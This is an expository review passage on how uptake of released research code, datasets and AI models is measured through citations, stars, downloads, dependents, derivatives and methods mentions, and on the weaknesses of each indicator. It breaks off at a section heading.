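# Measuring the use of released research code, datasets and models

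## What uptake means and what an indicator can show

A research artifact is code, a dataset, a model or an evaluation environment that researchers release for others to use. Most artifacts are announced in a release paper, which later authors usually cite instead of the artifact itself. Funders, hiring committees and the makers want to know about an artifact's uptake, meaning its use by people other than its makers. They use whatever can be counted, such as citations, stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, downloads, or the number of other projects that need the software to run. These counts often conflict because each records a different event.

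Seaborn, a Python library for drawing statistical charts, is a typical piece of released code. A researcher installs it once and then calls it from many scripts, often without reading anything its authors published. Mockus (2026), in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, counted 6,563 other software projects that depend on it. Researchers use datasets differently, to train a model or check results. The Softcite corpus, for example, records where human annotators found mentions of software in research articles. Mockus used it to test a set of automatic links between papers and software, and the links recovered none of the 65 relevant cases. Users can run a released model, such as Meta's language model Llama 2 (July 2023), unchanged, or they can fine-tune it (continue its training on their own data) to make a derivative model. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight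 AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, measured a model's influence by its cumulative number of fine-tuned derivatives, much as others measure a paper's influence by its citations.

A paper has readers, and its text stays fixed. Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best practices in software citation* that software goes through versions, gains contributors after the release paper has appeared and depends on other software. They suggest that tracking whether later work uses, mentions, builds upon or extends a tool may ultimately be more informative than counting citations.

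### Five stages of uptake

Uptake can be divided into five stages: noticing an artifact, obtaining a copy, running it, building something on it and, sometimes, changing practice because of it. Changed practice means a lasting difference in what researchers or developers do that would not have happened without the artifact. For example, a laboratory that draws all its charts with seaborn has built on it, but if its members would otherwise have drawn the same charts with another library, their practice has hardly changed.

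Research policy scholars have used ladders of this kind for decades. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) asked Canadian social scientists how far their results had travelled among practitioners, on a scale of six steps: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. They found that the main barrier was the first step, sending results to practitioners at all. Posting an artifact on a public site largely completes that step, so the stages here begin with noticing. The survey relied on researchers' own accounts of their influence, whereas people who use artifacts leave traces that do not depend on the makers' memory or modesty.

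The table matches each common indicator to the stage it observes most directly.

| Indicator | What one unit of it records | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Citation of the release paper | Later authors put the paper in their reference list | Noticing |
| GitHub star, or like on the model-sharing site Hugging Face | An account holder clicked a button | Noticing |
| GitHub fork | An account holder copied the repository | Obtaining |
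| Download or dataset load | A machine requested the files | Obtaining |
| Methods mention | Later authors state that they used the artifact | Running |
| Result in a developer's release document | A developer reports having run the benchmark | Running |
| Dependent | Another software project declares or imports the artifact as something it needs | Building on |
| Derivative model | Someone published a model adapted from the released one | Building on |
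| No routine count | Answering needs a comparison with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the artifact | Changing practice |

An indicator shows only the minimum that someone did with a release. For example, an author who cites a release paper may have used the dataset for years or may have read only the abstract.

The use of artifacts doesn't always fit the cumulative scale of Landry and colleagues, in which each step rests on the one below. A package can be installed as part of another package, and the machine's owner may never learn its name. Circl, Cloudflare's cryptography library, had 9,459 dependents in Mockus's data but only 150 stars. Different measures also favor different models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a survey of two million models on Hugging Face, found that the most downloaded model (2025) was a detector of explicit images, while the one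 with the most derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Neither model is more successful in general, since people use a filter as it is but adapt a generator to their own purposes.

The difference between obtaining a tool and running it is easy to overlook. In *Evaluation of Software Impact Designed for Biomedical Research*, Afiaz, Ivanov and colleagues (2023) note that unique downloads reflect how many people tried to get a tool, but not whether any of them found it useful. They recommend counting launches that last beyond a minimum time and users who come back. Few makers of freely downloadable code can measure either. In the paper's survey of 48 participants in a US cancer-software programme, respondents wished they could measure, among other things, what share of the presumed user base actually uses the tool and what users do with the results.

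### Constructs, indicators and metrics

The review *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, November 2026) uses three standard terms to separate what to count from what to conclude from the count. A construct is the property one wants to know about, such as scientific use. An indicator is an observable signal that people take as evidence of the construct. A metric is the defined, repeatable calculation that gives the indicator its value. If the construct is use of seaborn by other laboratories, downloads could be an indicator, and "downloads from the main Python registry over the last 30 days" would be a metric. Switching to a 90-day window would change the metric but would not provide new information about whether downloads are good evidence of use in laboratories.

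The review draws on 49 references that introduce, define, test, criticise or aggregate measures of research software. The reviewers started with works they already knew, followed citations forward and backward from eight foundational papers, and stopped when they no longer found new kinds of metric. They grouped the metrics into eight families: software quality, sustainability, findability and reproducibility, reuse and adoption, credit, community health, security, and environmental cost and performance. Most indicators of uptake fall under reuse and adoption. In that family, the reviewers rate the evidence as established for citations but only emerging for signals specific to software.

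Four confusions recur in their account:

- People cite stars as evidence of impact, when stars more directly indicate visibility and interest.
- Download counts pass for reuse, though they indicate access, and automated traffic can dominate them.
- Commits (recorded changes to code) indicate activity and say little about quality.
- Citation counts capture scholarly recognition and miss the value of keeping the software working.

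The reviewers offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how common each mistake is. This caution is appropriate because they started the selection from their own reading and report no check of agreement between independent coders. Mockus is one of the review's four authors, so the review and his study of dependents are not independent evidence.

Some current work treats an indicator as if it were the construct it is meant to measure. *SciImpact* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 215,928 pairs in which language models must pick the item with the greater impact. For code, the correct answer is the repository with at least twice as many stars; for datasets and models, it is the one with at least twice as many downloads. *SciImpact* groups all three under "artifact adoption". A language model that does well on the code pairs can predict stars from a project's description,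 but it may not be able to predict use.

Malviya-Thakur and colleagues also grade their claims about AI-assisted development as established, emerging or anticipated, and they grade very few as established. They consider it established at industrial scale that AI shifts human effort from writing code to reviewing it. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose by half in a year and the amount of code per change more than doubled, and AI agents accounted for most of the growth. The authors add that nobody has yet shown the same in research software. They also consider the energy use of machine-learning workloads established, along with the older problem that research software engineers get little credit, but they grade the evidence that AI-written code is harder to maintain as emerging.

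The predictions that matter most for measuring uptake are all labelled "anticipated". They are that automated installs will inflate reuse counts, that AI-written commits will make projects look busier than their maintainers are, and that gaming the indicators will become easier. One entry is worded as if automated installs already "increasingly" dominate download totals, but it is labelled as a projection, and the label is the safer guide. Mockus reports a census in which AI agents' share of commits, within projects that had adopted them, rose from 1.6% to 6.7% in one quarter. How much this misleads people who treat commits as a measure of human effort has not been measured.

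### Rank correlation and very large counts

Researchers usually compute a rank correlation to find out whether two indicators carry the same information. They sort the artifacts by each indicator and compare the positions, not the counts. The result ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), with 0 meaning no relation. The five science repositories with the most dependents in Mockus's data serve as an example.

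| Library | Dependents | Rank | Stars | Rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 12,864 | 1 | 56,634 | 1 | 0 |
| circl | 9,459 | 2 | 150 | 5 | 9 |
| seaborn | 6,563 | 3 | 7,546 | 3 | 0 |
| NLTK | 2,006 | 4 | 17,033 | 2 | 4 |
| einops | 1,567 | 5 | 2,381 | 4 | 1 |

When no two items tie, Spearman's formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

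The star counts also show why averages mislead. PyTorch has about two thirds of all the stars, which raises the mean to 16,749, well above the counts for three of the five libraries. The median, or middle value, is 7,546. If PyTorch had ten times as many stars, the mean would rise to 118,690, but the median and the rank correlation would not change. An ordinary correlation on the raw counts is also sensitive to extreme values. For these five libraries it is 0.61, double the rank correlation, largely because of PyTorch. In Mockus's full data, the raw-count correlation instead understates the association.

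Five rows from the top of a list can only illustrate the arithmetic. Across all 2,025 science repositories with at least one dependent, Mockus found a rank correlation of 0.36 between dependents and stars, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.40. This means roughly that if two repositories are drawn at random, the one with more stars will also have more dependents a little over six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

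*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same correlation, 0.36, between likes and monthly downloads for 66,909 Hugging Face models. The study started with 967,002 models of sufficient age and size, but requiring at least two likes removed 93% of them. The requirement was reasonable, because hundreds of thousands of models tied at zero or one like cannot be ranked meaningfully, but it means the correlation describes only the small minority of models that anyone had visibly noticed. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) found a similar pattern on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, where 62% of packages had no use in any outside repository and 76% had no stars on the registry itself.

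A few releases, by contrast, are used very heavily, a pattern statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. Bhandari and colleagues found that 249 of 714,018 Hugging Face models accounted for 80% of downloads, and that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of fine-tuned derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which drew and cleaned its sample differently, attributes 49.6% of all downloads to 2,875 models, which is less extreme but still very concentrated. The total downloads for everything a laboratory has released may therefore come almost entirely from one item.

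### Goodhart's law, gaming and honest miscounting

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This wording goes back to *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s when he proposed his own version, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

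Goodhart's law applies even when nobody cheats, though it is often used as a warning against cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates adversarial failures, in which someone with different aims manipulates the measure, from failures that need no bad intent. In its simplest case, the measure is the true quantity plus random noise, so selecting the highest scores selects for noise as well as merit. A funder who backs the ten most downloaded tools will tend to pick some that rank highly because of automated builds, which reinstall and test software at every change, even if every developer is honest.

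Gaming here means raising an indicator without raising what it is meant to show, for example by buying stars from fake accounts. Honest miscounting happens whether or not anyone cares about the number, and it can make the count too high or too low. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models, lists automated pipelines, bots and repeated requests among the things that inflate downloads, especially for small models. It also describes how a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and serve a large deployment from there, adding only one to the public count. Better counting rules can reduce these errors, but they work less well against gaming because people who benefit from a high number can adapt to the new rules.

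Download counts are still useful despite these problems. *Economies of Open Intelligence* argues that downloads, once filtered and normalised, are by far the most reliable measure of adoption available, and *The ATOM Report* finds that all available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and follow the same trends. Agreement on broad trends is good evidence about model families and the field as a whole, but much weaker evidence about a single small model, since inflation is worst for small models according to the same report.

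Many actions that raise a model's download count are neither cheating nor accidental. Hugging Face lets visitors sort models by downloads or likes, so a high count attracts more visitors, who may raise it further. Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer documentation and more code examples, and they use their findings to advise people who publish models. A developer who follows this advice may write instructions that help strangers run the model, which is real uptake, or may just pad the page, and the download count could rise in both cases.

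## Citations of papers that release code, data or models

A citation takes more effort than a download, because someone has to write a paper and choose what to cite. But authors cite papers for very different reasons. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) counted the citations of papers from Brazil's main AI conference. By May 2026, the 2020 paper that released BERTimbau, a language model for Brazilian Portuguese, had 1,008 citations. One citing author may have fine-tuned the model for a medical task. Others may only have copied its published scores into a comparison table, mentioned it as background to show that Portuguese models exist, or criticized its training data. Each of these adds one to the citation count, so telling them apart requires reading the citing papers.

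The count also includes citations that credit a paper's idea rather than its release. Many machine-learning papers propose a method and link to code for it, but readers can often rebuild the method from the text alone. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) recounts that Edward Raff tried to do so for 255 papers without consulting the official code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. He counted a success when at least three quarters of a paper's claims held up. Anyone who reimplements a method this way and then cites the paper is crediting the idea, but citation databases record that citation the same way as one from a person who ran the released code.

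It is easier to treat citations of a paper as citations of its code, data or model when that release is the paper's main contribution. Joshi and Croft (2026), in *Open Science in Astrophysics*, describe a norm in cosmology of citing the papers behind large simulations and sky surveys whenever a study uses results from them. The number of citations of such a paper probably tracks use of the data fairly closely, although some citations will come from people who relied on someone else's analysis without using the data themselves.

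### Papers with and without released code

Many researchers have asked whether papers that release code collect more citations than papers that do not. Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, looked at papers from 2016 to 2021 at NeurIPS, ICRA and CDC, leading conferences in machine learning, robotics and control. They compared papers from the same year but controlled for nothing else. At NeurIPS, the median paper with code always had at least as many citations as the median paper without it, and the most cited 1% of papers from 2016 to 2020 all had code. Results at the other two conferences were mostly similar, but in nearly every year 5% of their papers or fewer had code, so those comparisons rest on very few papers with code.

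Zhou and colleagues describe these results as a "positive impact" of open code, but their design doesn't support a causal claim. They collected the data in August 2022. When a NeurIPS paper from before 2021 contained no link to code, they looked up its title on a website that matches papers with code. This search would also find code released after a paper had become popular, in which case the citations may have prompted the release.

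Older results from neighbouring fields are less uniform. In computational linguistics, *The Role of Open Code in Scholarly Communication* (2023) found that papers with open code had more citations on average in most years between 2006 and 2017. In software engineering, *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found that papers with a repository were cited less than others when GitHub was new, but have consistently been cited more since 2016. Early sharers may have been a different group of researchers from those who share code today.

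Hicsonmez and colleagues examined papers accepted from 2021 to 2025 at five machine learning and computer vision conferences (CVPR, ICCV, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Papers with official code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. This is the largest difference in any of the studies here, but it is also among the least adjusted, since they used no controls, and they call their analysis correlational. They also found that the share of papers with code fell at all five conferences in 2025. In data pooled across years, that fall alone would widen the gap, because more of the papers without code would be new and have had little time to collect citations.

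An average can also depend on a single paper. Almeida and colleagues compared 694 Brazilian conference papers that were at least three years old. The 208 papers with a link to public code or data averaged 12.5 citations, and the other 486 averaged 7.2. Both groups had a median of 4, and a rank-based test showed no reliable difference between them (p = 0.47). One paper, BERTimbau, accounts for most of the gap in averages. Without it, the average for papers with a link would fall to about 7.7.

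Other studies have tried to compare similar papers. Kang, Kang and Jang (2023), in *Papers with code or without code?*, used nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs each paper that has a repository with the most similar paper that lacks one. According to Almeida and colleagues, who list the study under a different first author, it found a citation rate about 20% higher after the creation of a GitHub repository. Matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers have measured, so it cannot correct for interest that a paper was already attracting when its authors decided to post the code.

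Two large regression studies by overlapping teams reached different answers. *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024) covered about 122,000 articles, nearly 85% of them from the open-access publisher PLOS. It controlled for field, number of authors and the authors' average h-index (an author with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each). Articles with data in a public repository had 4.3% more citations, but sharing code made no significant difference.

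Colavizza, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz (2025), in *An analysis of the effects of open science indicators on citations*, then studied French publications from 2020 to 2022. Software sharing was associated with 13.5% more citations and data sharing with 14.3% more. This time the team had no h-index data, which they call the most significant limitation on comparing the two studies. The French publications also cover a much wider range of disciplines and journals, so author reputation may not explain the whole advantage for code. Extra controls can also increase an estimate. In the French data, adding field, publication type and several other variables raised the figure for software from 6.5% to 13.5%.

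| Study | Papers | Main controls | Papers with code, compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | NeurIPS, ICRA and CDC, 2016–2021 | Year | Usually a higher median |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | Five machine-learning and vision conferences, 2021–2025 | None | More than twice the mean |
| Almeida and colleagues | 694 Brazilian AI papers, 2015–2022 (code or data) | None, but all papers at least three years old | Higher mean, same median |
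| Kang and colleagues | Machine-learning papers | Matching with similar papers | About 20% more |
| Colavizza and colleagues (mostly PLOS) | 121,999 articles, 2018–2023 | Date, field, authors, h-index, journal | No significant difference |
| Colavizza and colleagues (France) | About 338,000 publications with software data, 2020–2022 | Date, field, authors, publication type, open access | 13.5% more |
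| Joshi and Croft | 53,194 astrophysics papers, 2021–2025 | Age, authors, length, grants, subfield | 16% more |

### How age reversed the astrophysics result

In Joshi and Croft's study, the association between sharing code and citations depended heavily on the controls. They treated a paper as sharing code if its record in NASA's literature database linked to GitHub, which was true of only 337 papers, or 0.6%. These papers had a median of 3 citations, compared with 5 for the rest, but after adjustment, sharing code was associated with 16% more citations.

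The adjustment is a regression of the form

log(1 + citations) = α + β₁·code + β₂·data + β₃·open access + β₄·age + other controls + error,

where "code" is 1 for a paper with a GitHub link and 0 otherwise. The other controls are the number of authors, the length of the paper, the number of grants and the subfield. Each β is the expected change in the logarithm when that feature changes by one unit and the others stay the same. The estimate for code is 0.144, and since e^0.144 is about 1.155, this gives the reported 16%. The standard error of 0.048 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5% to 27%. For a paper that would otherwise have five citations, the central estimate amounts to about one more.

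Without adjustment for age, papers with code had fewer citations because they were younger. Their average age was 1.8 years, against 2.4 years for the rest, and each additional year was associated with about 45% more citations (a coefficient of 0.374). The gap of 0.6 years lowers the expected logarithm by 0.6 × 0.374 ≈ 0.224, while code raises it by 0.144. The net change is −0.080, or about 8% fewer citations.

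Age does not seem to explain the whole raw gap, though. Adding one to each median, as the regression does, gives 4 and 6, a difference of a third, which is much more than 8%. Some of the remainder may come from the other control variables, and some from comparing medians when the regression uses averages. Joshi and Croft also acknowledge that their model cannot fully capture how citations build up for very young papers. Their simpler comparison of papers from the same calendar year supports their explanation. Papers with code had the higher median in most years, although there were few of them in any one year.

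Several weaknesses remain after these controls. Code on GitLab or a personal website did not count as shared code, so the comparison group includes some papers that did share. About 59% of the sample had no keywords or none that matched any of the six subfields, so the control for subfield is rather coarse. The authors had no measure of journal prestige, which they name as the most likely remaining source of bias. They consider it less of a problem for code than for open access, because most journals do not yet have systematic policies on code.

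### From more citations to use of the code

None of these comparisons measures whether anyone ran the code. If papers with code are cited more, one explanation is that people used the code and cited the paper for it. Other explanations would also account for the pattern, and there is separate evidence for some of them.

Publicity is one possible explanation for the higher citation counts of papers that release code. A preprint, a version of a paper posted before formal publication, gives readers nothing to run. Yet preprints were associated with 20.2% more citations in the mostly PLOS sample and 19% more in the French one, both larger differences than for code. At the Brazilian conference, papers with a preprint had a median of 10 citations and the others a median of 4. Released artifacts and industry co-authors, the other two signals examined there, showed no reliable difference. Some of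 the preprint advantage may reflect who posts preprints, but earlier and wider visibility could plausibly produce an advantage as large as the one for code. Authors who prepare a repository may also give more talks and post more about their work, and the regressions don't control for either.

Stronger teams may both share more and be cited more. In astrophysics, papers with five or more grants shared code and data about twice as often as papers with none. Controlling for the number of grants changed Joshi and Croft's estimates by less than 10%, which counts against funding as the main explanation. But the number of grants is only a rough measure of a team's resources, because one large NASA grant counts for less than five small travel awards.

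It is also possible that better papers are more likely to come with code. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) models the yearly citations of machine-learning papers that Raff had earlier tried to reproduce. Papers he had managed to reproduce had higher citation rates, and so did papers with code. Because he had worked without the official code, the first result suggests that clear and correct papers attract citations regardless of what they release. Papers with more tables also had higher rates, and Raff mentions that tables may make it easier for later authors to reuse the reported results. Citing a paper for that kind of comparison doesn't require running anything. Raff notes that the sample is biased, since he had chosen many of the papers out of personal interest.

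Fields differ in how often researchers share code and how often they cite. In the PLOS study, the share of articles with code ranged from 7% to 36% across disciplines. Pooling fields can mislead, as Raff showed by reanalysing replication studies from psychology, economics and social science to see whether papers that replicated had more citations. With one standard model, Google Scholar's counts showed no relationship and Semantic Scholar's showed a strong one, even though their counts for individual papers largely agreed. The results conflicted because the model combined fields with different citation habits. When he allowed each field its own citation rate, neither database showed a relationship in any of the three.

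A related problem is that many papers without code, such as purely theoretical ones, had none to release. It is fairer to compare papers whose authors wrote and shared software with papers whose authors wrote software but didn't share it. The French study separates creating from sharing. In its simpler model, creating a dataset was associated with about 14% more citations even if the authors never shared it, and sharing it with a further 14%. For software, the figures were about 3% and 6.5%. Comparing data sharers with everyone else would attribute both increases to sharing.

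The way researchers detect releases adds to the uncertainty. Almeida and colleagues searched each paper's text for links to GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and similar sites, so a paper that used and linked to another group's Kaggle dataset could count as having released an artifact.

The limited evidence on reuse suggests that it is very uneven. Hicsonmez and colleagues also counted how often the repositories in their study acknowledged earlier ones, which usually means that the authors borrowed or modified existing code. The most acknowledged 20% of repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements. The finding that papers with code are cited twice as often on average is therefore a poor guide to whether others built on any particular release.

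Joshi and Croft found no significant relationship between repository size and citations (p = 0.22), and concluded that the act of sharing matters more than the amount shared. Size is a poor guide to usefulness, so the result is not strong evidence against reuse. If their conclusion is right, however, it fits better with another explanation they discuss, that open code signals the authors' confidence in their work. Readers could respond to that signal without opening the repository, so even an experiment proving that released code brings extra citations would not prove that the citing authors had used it.

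### Citations compared with an artifact's own numbers

A more direct test would compare each paper's citations with the downloads of its own dataset or model. SciImpact, the benchmark in which language models pick the item with the greater impact, covers both measures but does not link them. Zhu and colleagues collected citation counts for papers from 2001 to 2020 in the leading venues of 19 fields, and took download counts from two separate collections of Hugging Face pages. Each question compares two papers or two models, so the benchmark gives no correlation between a paper's citations and the downloads of its own dataset or model.

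Results from Zhu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that different kinds of impact share predictable features. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on all seven kinds in their benchmark, which also include awards, patents and media attention. The model chose correctly 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 63.2% for separate copies each fine-tuned on a single kind. Training on some kinds of impact thus seems to help predict others, but the experiment does not isolate citations and downloads, and the combined model also had far more training examples.

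*What Makes a Popular Academic AI Repository?* (2020) compared citations with stars directly by matching AI papers with their own GitHub repositories, using citation counts from April 2019. Among papers from the same year, the rank correlation between citations and stars was above 0.7 in every year tested. This is about twice the 0.36 that Mockus found between stars and dependents in a different set of repositories. Citations and stars may correlate so strongly because both mainly reflect how many people have noticed a piece of work. If so, a high star count adds little to the evidence from a high citation count.

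### Bought, padded and invented references

Authors can also raise their citation counts on purpose by agreeing to cite one another or by buying citations through a paper mill, a business that produces fake or worthless papers for sale. Text generators have made such papers cheaper to write. Hicsonmez and colleagues refer to numerous reports of dishonest papers written partly or wholly by AI, including copies of genuine papers, papers with invented references and paper-mill products meant to boost citations. They add that the preprint site arXiv now requires first-time posters to have an endorsement. They do not estimate how many citations are affected or discuss release papers separately. We can reasonably conclude that manipulation happens, but not that it has distorted the count for any given artifact.

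A reference to a nonexistent paper doesn't add to a real paper's citation count unless a database matches it to the wrong work. In their PLOS study, Colavizza and colleagues counted only references with a valid identifier, such as a DOI. A rule like this should exclude most references to nonexistent papers, but not the real, irrelevant references that pad a machine-written paper, since those have valid identifiers too.

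The same rule can also miss genuine citations. A preprint and its published version have different identifiers, so the PLOS study did not count citations of preprints. An artifact whose users mostly cite the preprint would look less influential than it is.

People may keep citing a paper after it has been discredited. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study of AI papers in which only 0.05% had been retracted, but some of those received up to eight times more citations after the retraction. A few of the later citations may be warnings rather than endorsements, but both are included in the total.

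Checking where citations come from is a partial safeguard. Almeida and colleagues identified 41 other papers at the same Brazilian conference that cite BERTimbau, far more than they found for any other paper there. These are a small share of its 1,008 citations, but they come from a known venue that selects its papers, and anyone with access can read them to see what their authors did with the model.

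## Signs of use in the text of later papers

If authors write in a methods section that they trained a classifier with a particular tool, that is stronger evidence of use than a citation, which may credit only a paper's idea. Li, Chen and Yan (2018) note in *Challenges of measuring the impact of software* that authors have often cited the 1995 paper on LAMMPS, a simulation program, for its method rather than because they used the program. Searching methods sections also finds users who name a tool without citing it. The evidence is still the authors' own account, which readers can seldom check.

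Finding a methods mention takes four steps. Suppose a biomedical paper reports models built with "sklearn.svm". A reader or a program must first recognise this as the name of software, and then identify it as part of scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library that other authors write as "Scikit Learn" or "sklearn". The third step is to check that the sentence reports use and not, say, a comparison with someone else's results. The last is to link the mention to the right repository and, ideally, the right version.

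### Hand counts

*Improving the visibility of scholarly software work*, Howison's proposal for a grant starting in 2016, includes as an attachment a study that Howison and Julia Bullard made the year before. They read 90 biology articles from 2000 to 2010, 30 from each of three groups of journals ranked by impact factor, and found 286 mentions of software in 59 of the articles.

| How the authors referred to the software | Mentions | Share |
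|---|---|---|
| Cited a publication | 105 | 37% |
| Cited a user manual | 6 | 2% |
| Cited the project's name or website | 15 | 5% |
| Named it like a laboratory instrument, usually with its maker and a place | 53 | 19% |
| Gave a web address in the text or a footnote | 13 | 5% |
| Gave only the name | 90 | 31% |
| Gave no name | 4 | 1% |

Later summaries of this study disagree because they draw the line between formal and informal mentions in different places. Citations to publications make up 37% of mentions. Including citations to manuals raises the share to 39%, and including everything with an entry in the reference list raises it to 44%. *Understanding progress in software citation* gives the share that appeared in bibliographies as 39%, which is slightly too low. The range of 31–43% in Van-Lane and colleagues is the 95% confidence interval around the 37%. By any of these definitions,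 a search of reference lists would miss more than half of the mentions.

Actual use must be higher still, because some articles contain statistics or figures that obviously required software the authors never named. Howison and Bullard considered counting these articles but decided that this would be too speculative. Van-Lane and colleagues point out that studies of this kind therefore overstate how often researchers cite the software they use. They also report formal citation rates of only 16–25% from larger studies. In earlier work that the proposal describes, Howison and James Herbsleb interviewed researchers about the software used in three of their papers and then traced its dependencies. The papers named very few of the packages and none of the dependencies.

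Informal mentions are also more common for some kinds of software than others. In the biology articles, authors used the instrument style for 35% of mentions of proprietary software, but less than 10% of mentions of open-source or free non-commercial software. A ranking based on reference lists would therefore favour tools written by academics, who more often have a paper to cite. Versions are even harder to recover. Authors gave a version for 28% of the programs they mentioned, and the researchers could find that exact version in only 5% of cases.

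Even formal citations can be hard to add up. Li and colleagues studied lme4, an R package for analysing grouped data, such as repeated measurements of the same people. They identified ten items that a paper could cite for it: three published articles, four unpublished manuscripts that came with the package, and three project pages. In the citation database Web of Science, the developers' official article had 7,418 citations and the package's page on CRAN, the main R repository, had 4,157. Six other items had 312 between them. Only three papers cited both the official article and the CRAN page, so counting citations of the article alone would have missed more than a third of the total.

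The CRAN page also appeared in the database under 119 records, with varying authors, titles and years. An index designed to track citations of data and software had caught 259 citations of the page, about 6% of the number in Web of Science. Citations of the page began to fall around 2015, when the developers' article became the official reference and its citations rose, so anyone who followed only the page would have concluded that researchers were abandoning lme4.

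### Extracting software names automatically

Reading papers by hand is too slow to cover a whole field. The Softcite corpus took 36 student assistants two years to produce. Istrate, Li and colleagues (2022) at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation that funds scientific software, used this corpus to train a program that finds mentions of software in papers. *A large dataset of software mentions in the biomedical literature* describes the resulting dataset, CZ Software Mentions, which covers 3.8 million open-access papers from the PubMed Central archive and an overlapping collection of 16.8 million papers from publishers.

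The program is a version of SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text. On Softcite's articles, 91% of the names it extracted were correct (its precision), and it found 94% of the names it should have found (its recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.92. Howison describes an earlier program, based on hand-written rules, that had reached 80% precision and 64% recall.

Performance was worse on the larger collection. When specialist curators checked the most frequent names from the main part of PubMed Central, they accepted 79.5% of the top 1,000 as software and 69.7% of the top 10,000. About half of the names they did not accept in the top 1,000 were databases, hardware, websites or terms they couldn't classify, and the rest were other things that were not software. Some cases are hard for people too, and four curators who judged the same 100 names had an agreement score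 of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

*NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025) reports a similar drop in a later competition, in which six teams built systems to extract software names along with details such as versions and web addresses. The best F1 score was 0.89 in the first phase but 0.63 on text unlike the training data. Detecting software mentions still seems to be an unsolved problem for anyone searching a new field, although Mockus describes it as solved.

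Once the program has extracted the names, it must group those that refer to the same tool. Istrate and colleagues found 1,361 ways of writing SPSS, a commercial statistics package. Their method joins two names if a software registry lists them as synonyms or if their spellings are almost identical, then clusters the joined names and labels each cluster with its most common spelling. In the curators' check, 95% of the pairs the method joined belonged together, but it joined only 56% of the pairs it should have. A tool's mentions may therefore be spread over several entries, so the count for its main entry will tend to be too low.

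### Linking names to repositories

Istrate and colleagues linked names to software by searching for exact matches in GitHub and four registries, and asked curators to check 50 of the links. Of the 15 links to the registries, 14 were correct and 1 was unclear. Of the 35 links to GitHub, 13 were correct, 3 were wrong and 19 were unclear. Anyone can give a GitHub repository any name, and some of the matching repositories were empty. GitHub supplied 64% of the links in the dataset.

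Druskat, Chue Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Don't mention it*, checked the links independently. They took 100 mentions of names that the CZ curators had accepted as software, and judged that 23 were not software. They considered 78 mentions suitable for linking. Of these, 16 had no link, 7 had links to several different programs, and 55 had a link to a single program. That program was the wrong one in 36 of the 55 cases (65.4%). Only 19 of the 78 mentions (24%) led unambiguously to the right software.

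The 65.4% error rate can't be applied to all links in the corpus, because Druskat and colleagues sampled one mention per name, so an obscure script had the same chance of selection as SPSS. The rate is also based on only 55 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 77%. The audit's abstract reverses two results. It gives 20.5% as the share of mentions with a link, but that is the share without one, and Mockus repeats the error. It also states that 54% of mentions in a second dataset, drawn from COVID-19 papers, were not software, but the count in the paper is 69 of 150, or 46%.

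Mockus recovered none of the 65 known cases in Softcite, which is further evidence that linking is the weakest step. Researchers who need only the names of tools can skip linking, though they still face errors in recognising and grouping them. *The software space of science* (2026) still relies on the corpus because it captures informal mentions that citation counts leave out.

### Datasets and AI models

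*Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) used similar methods to find datasets. Two investigators screened 1,125 conference papers on educational technology by hand and found that references to datasets appeared most often in the methods section. When a paper reused a dataset without linking to it, they followed the paper's references back through earlier papers until they found a link.

*Multi-Disciplinary Dataset Discovery from Citation-Verified Literature Contexts* (2026) lists several benchmarks for programs that find mentions of datasets automatically, including SciERC for computer science papers and SciREX for whole documents. Some programs label each word as part of a dataset's name or not, while others answer a question such as "Which dataset did the authors use?" According to a comparison summarised in *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026),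 programs that answer questions are better at finding datasets missing from their training data. This helps when measuring the use of a new release.

*AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (2026) reports that its program for finding datasets had precision above 99% and recall of 83–87% on a set of World Bank working papers. A count based on this program would include almost no false datasets but miss about one in seven real ones. The program may be less accurate on machine-learning papers, since the software extractors were much less accurate on unfamiliar text.

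In AI research, the artifact is often a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) used language models to read the full text of 4,766 papers that evaluated AI systems and record details such as the main model tested and the date of the evaluation. It cites earlier work in which two OpenAI models extracted objective details from 159 medical papers with 85.9% to 100% accuracy, depending on the item. Judging how a paper used the artifacts it names is harder than extracting such details.

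### Used, compared or background

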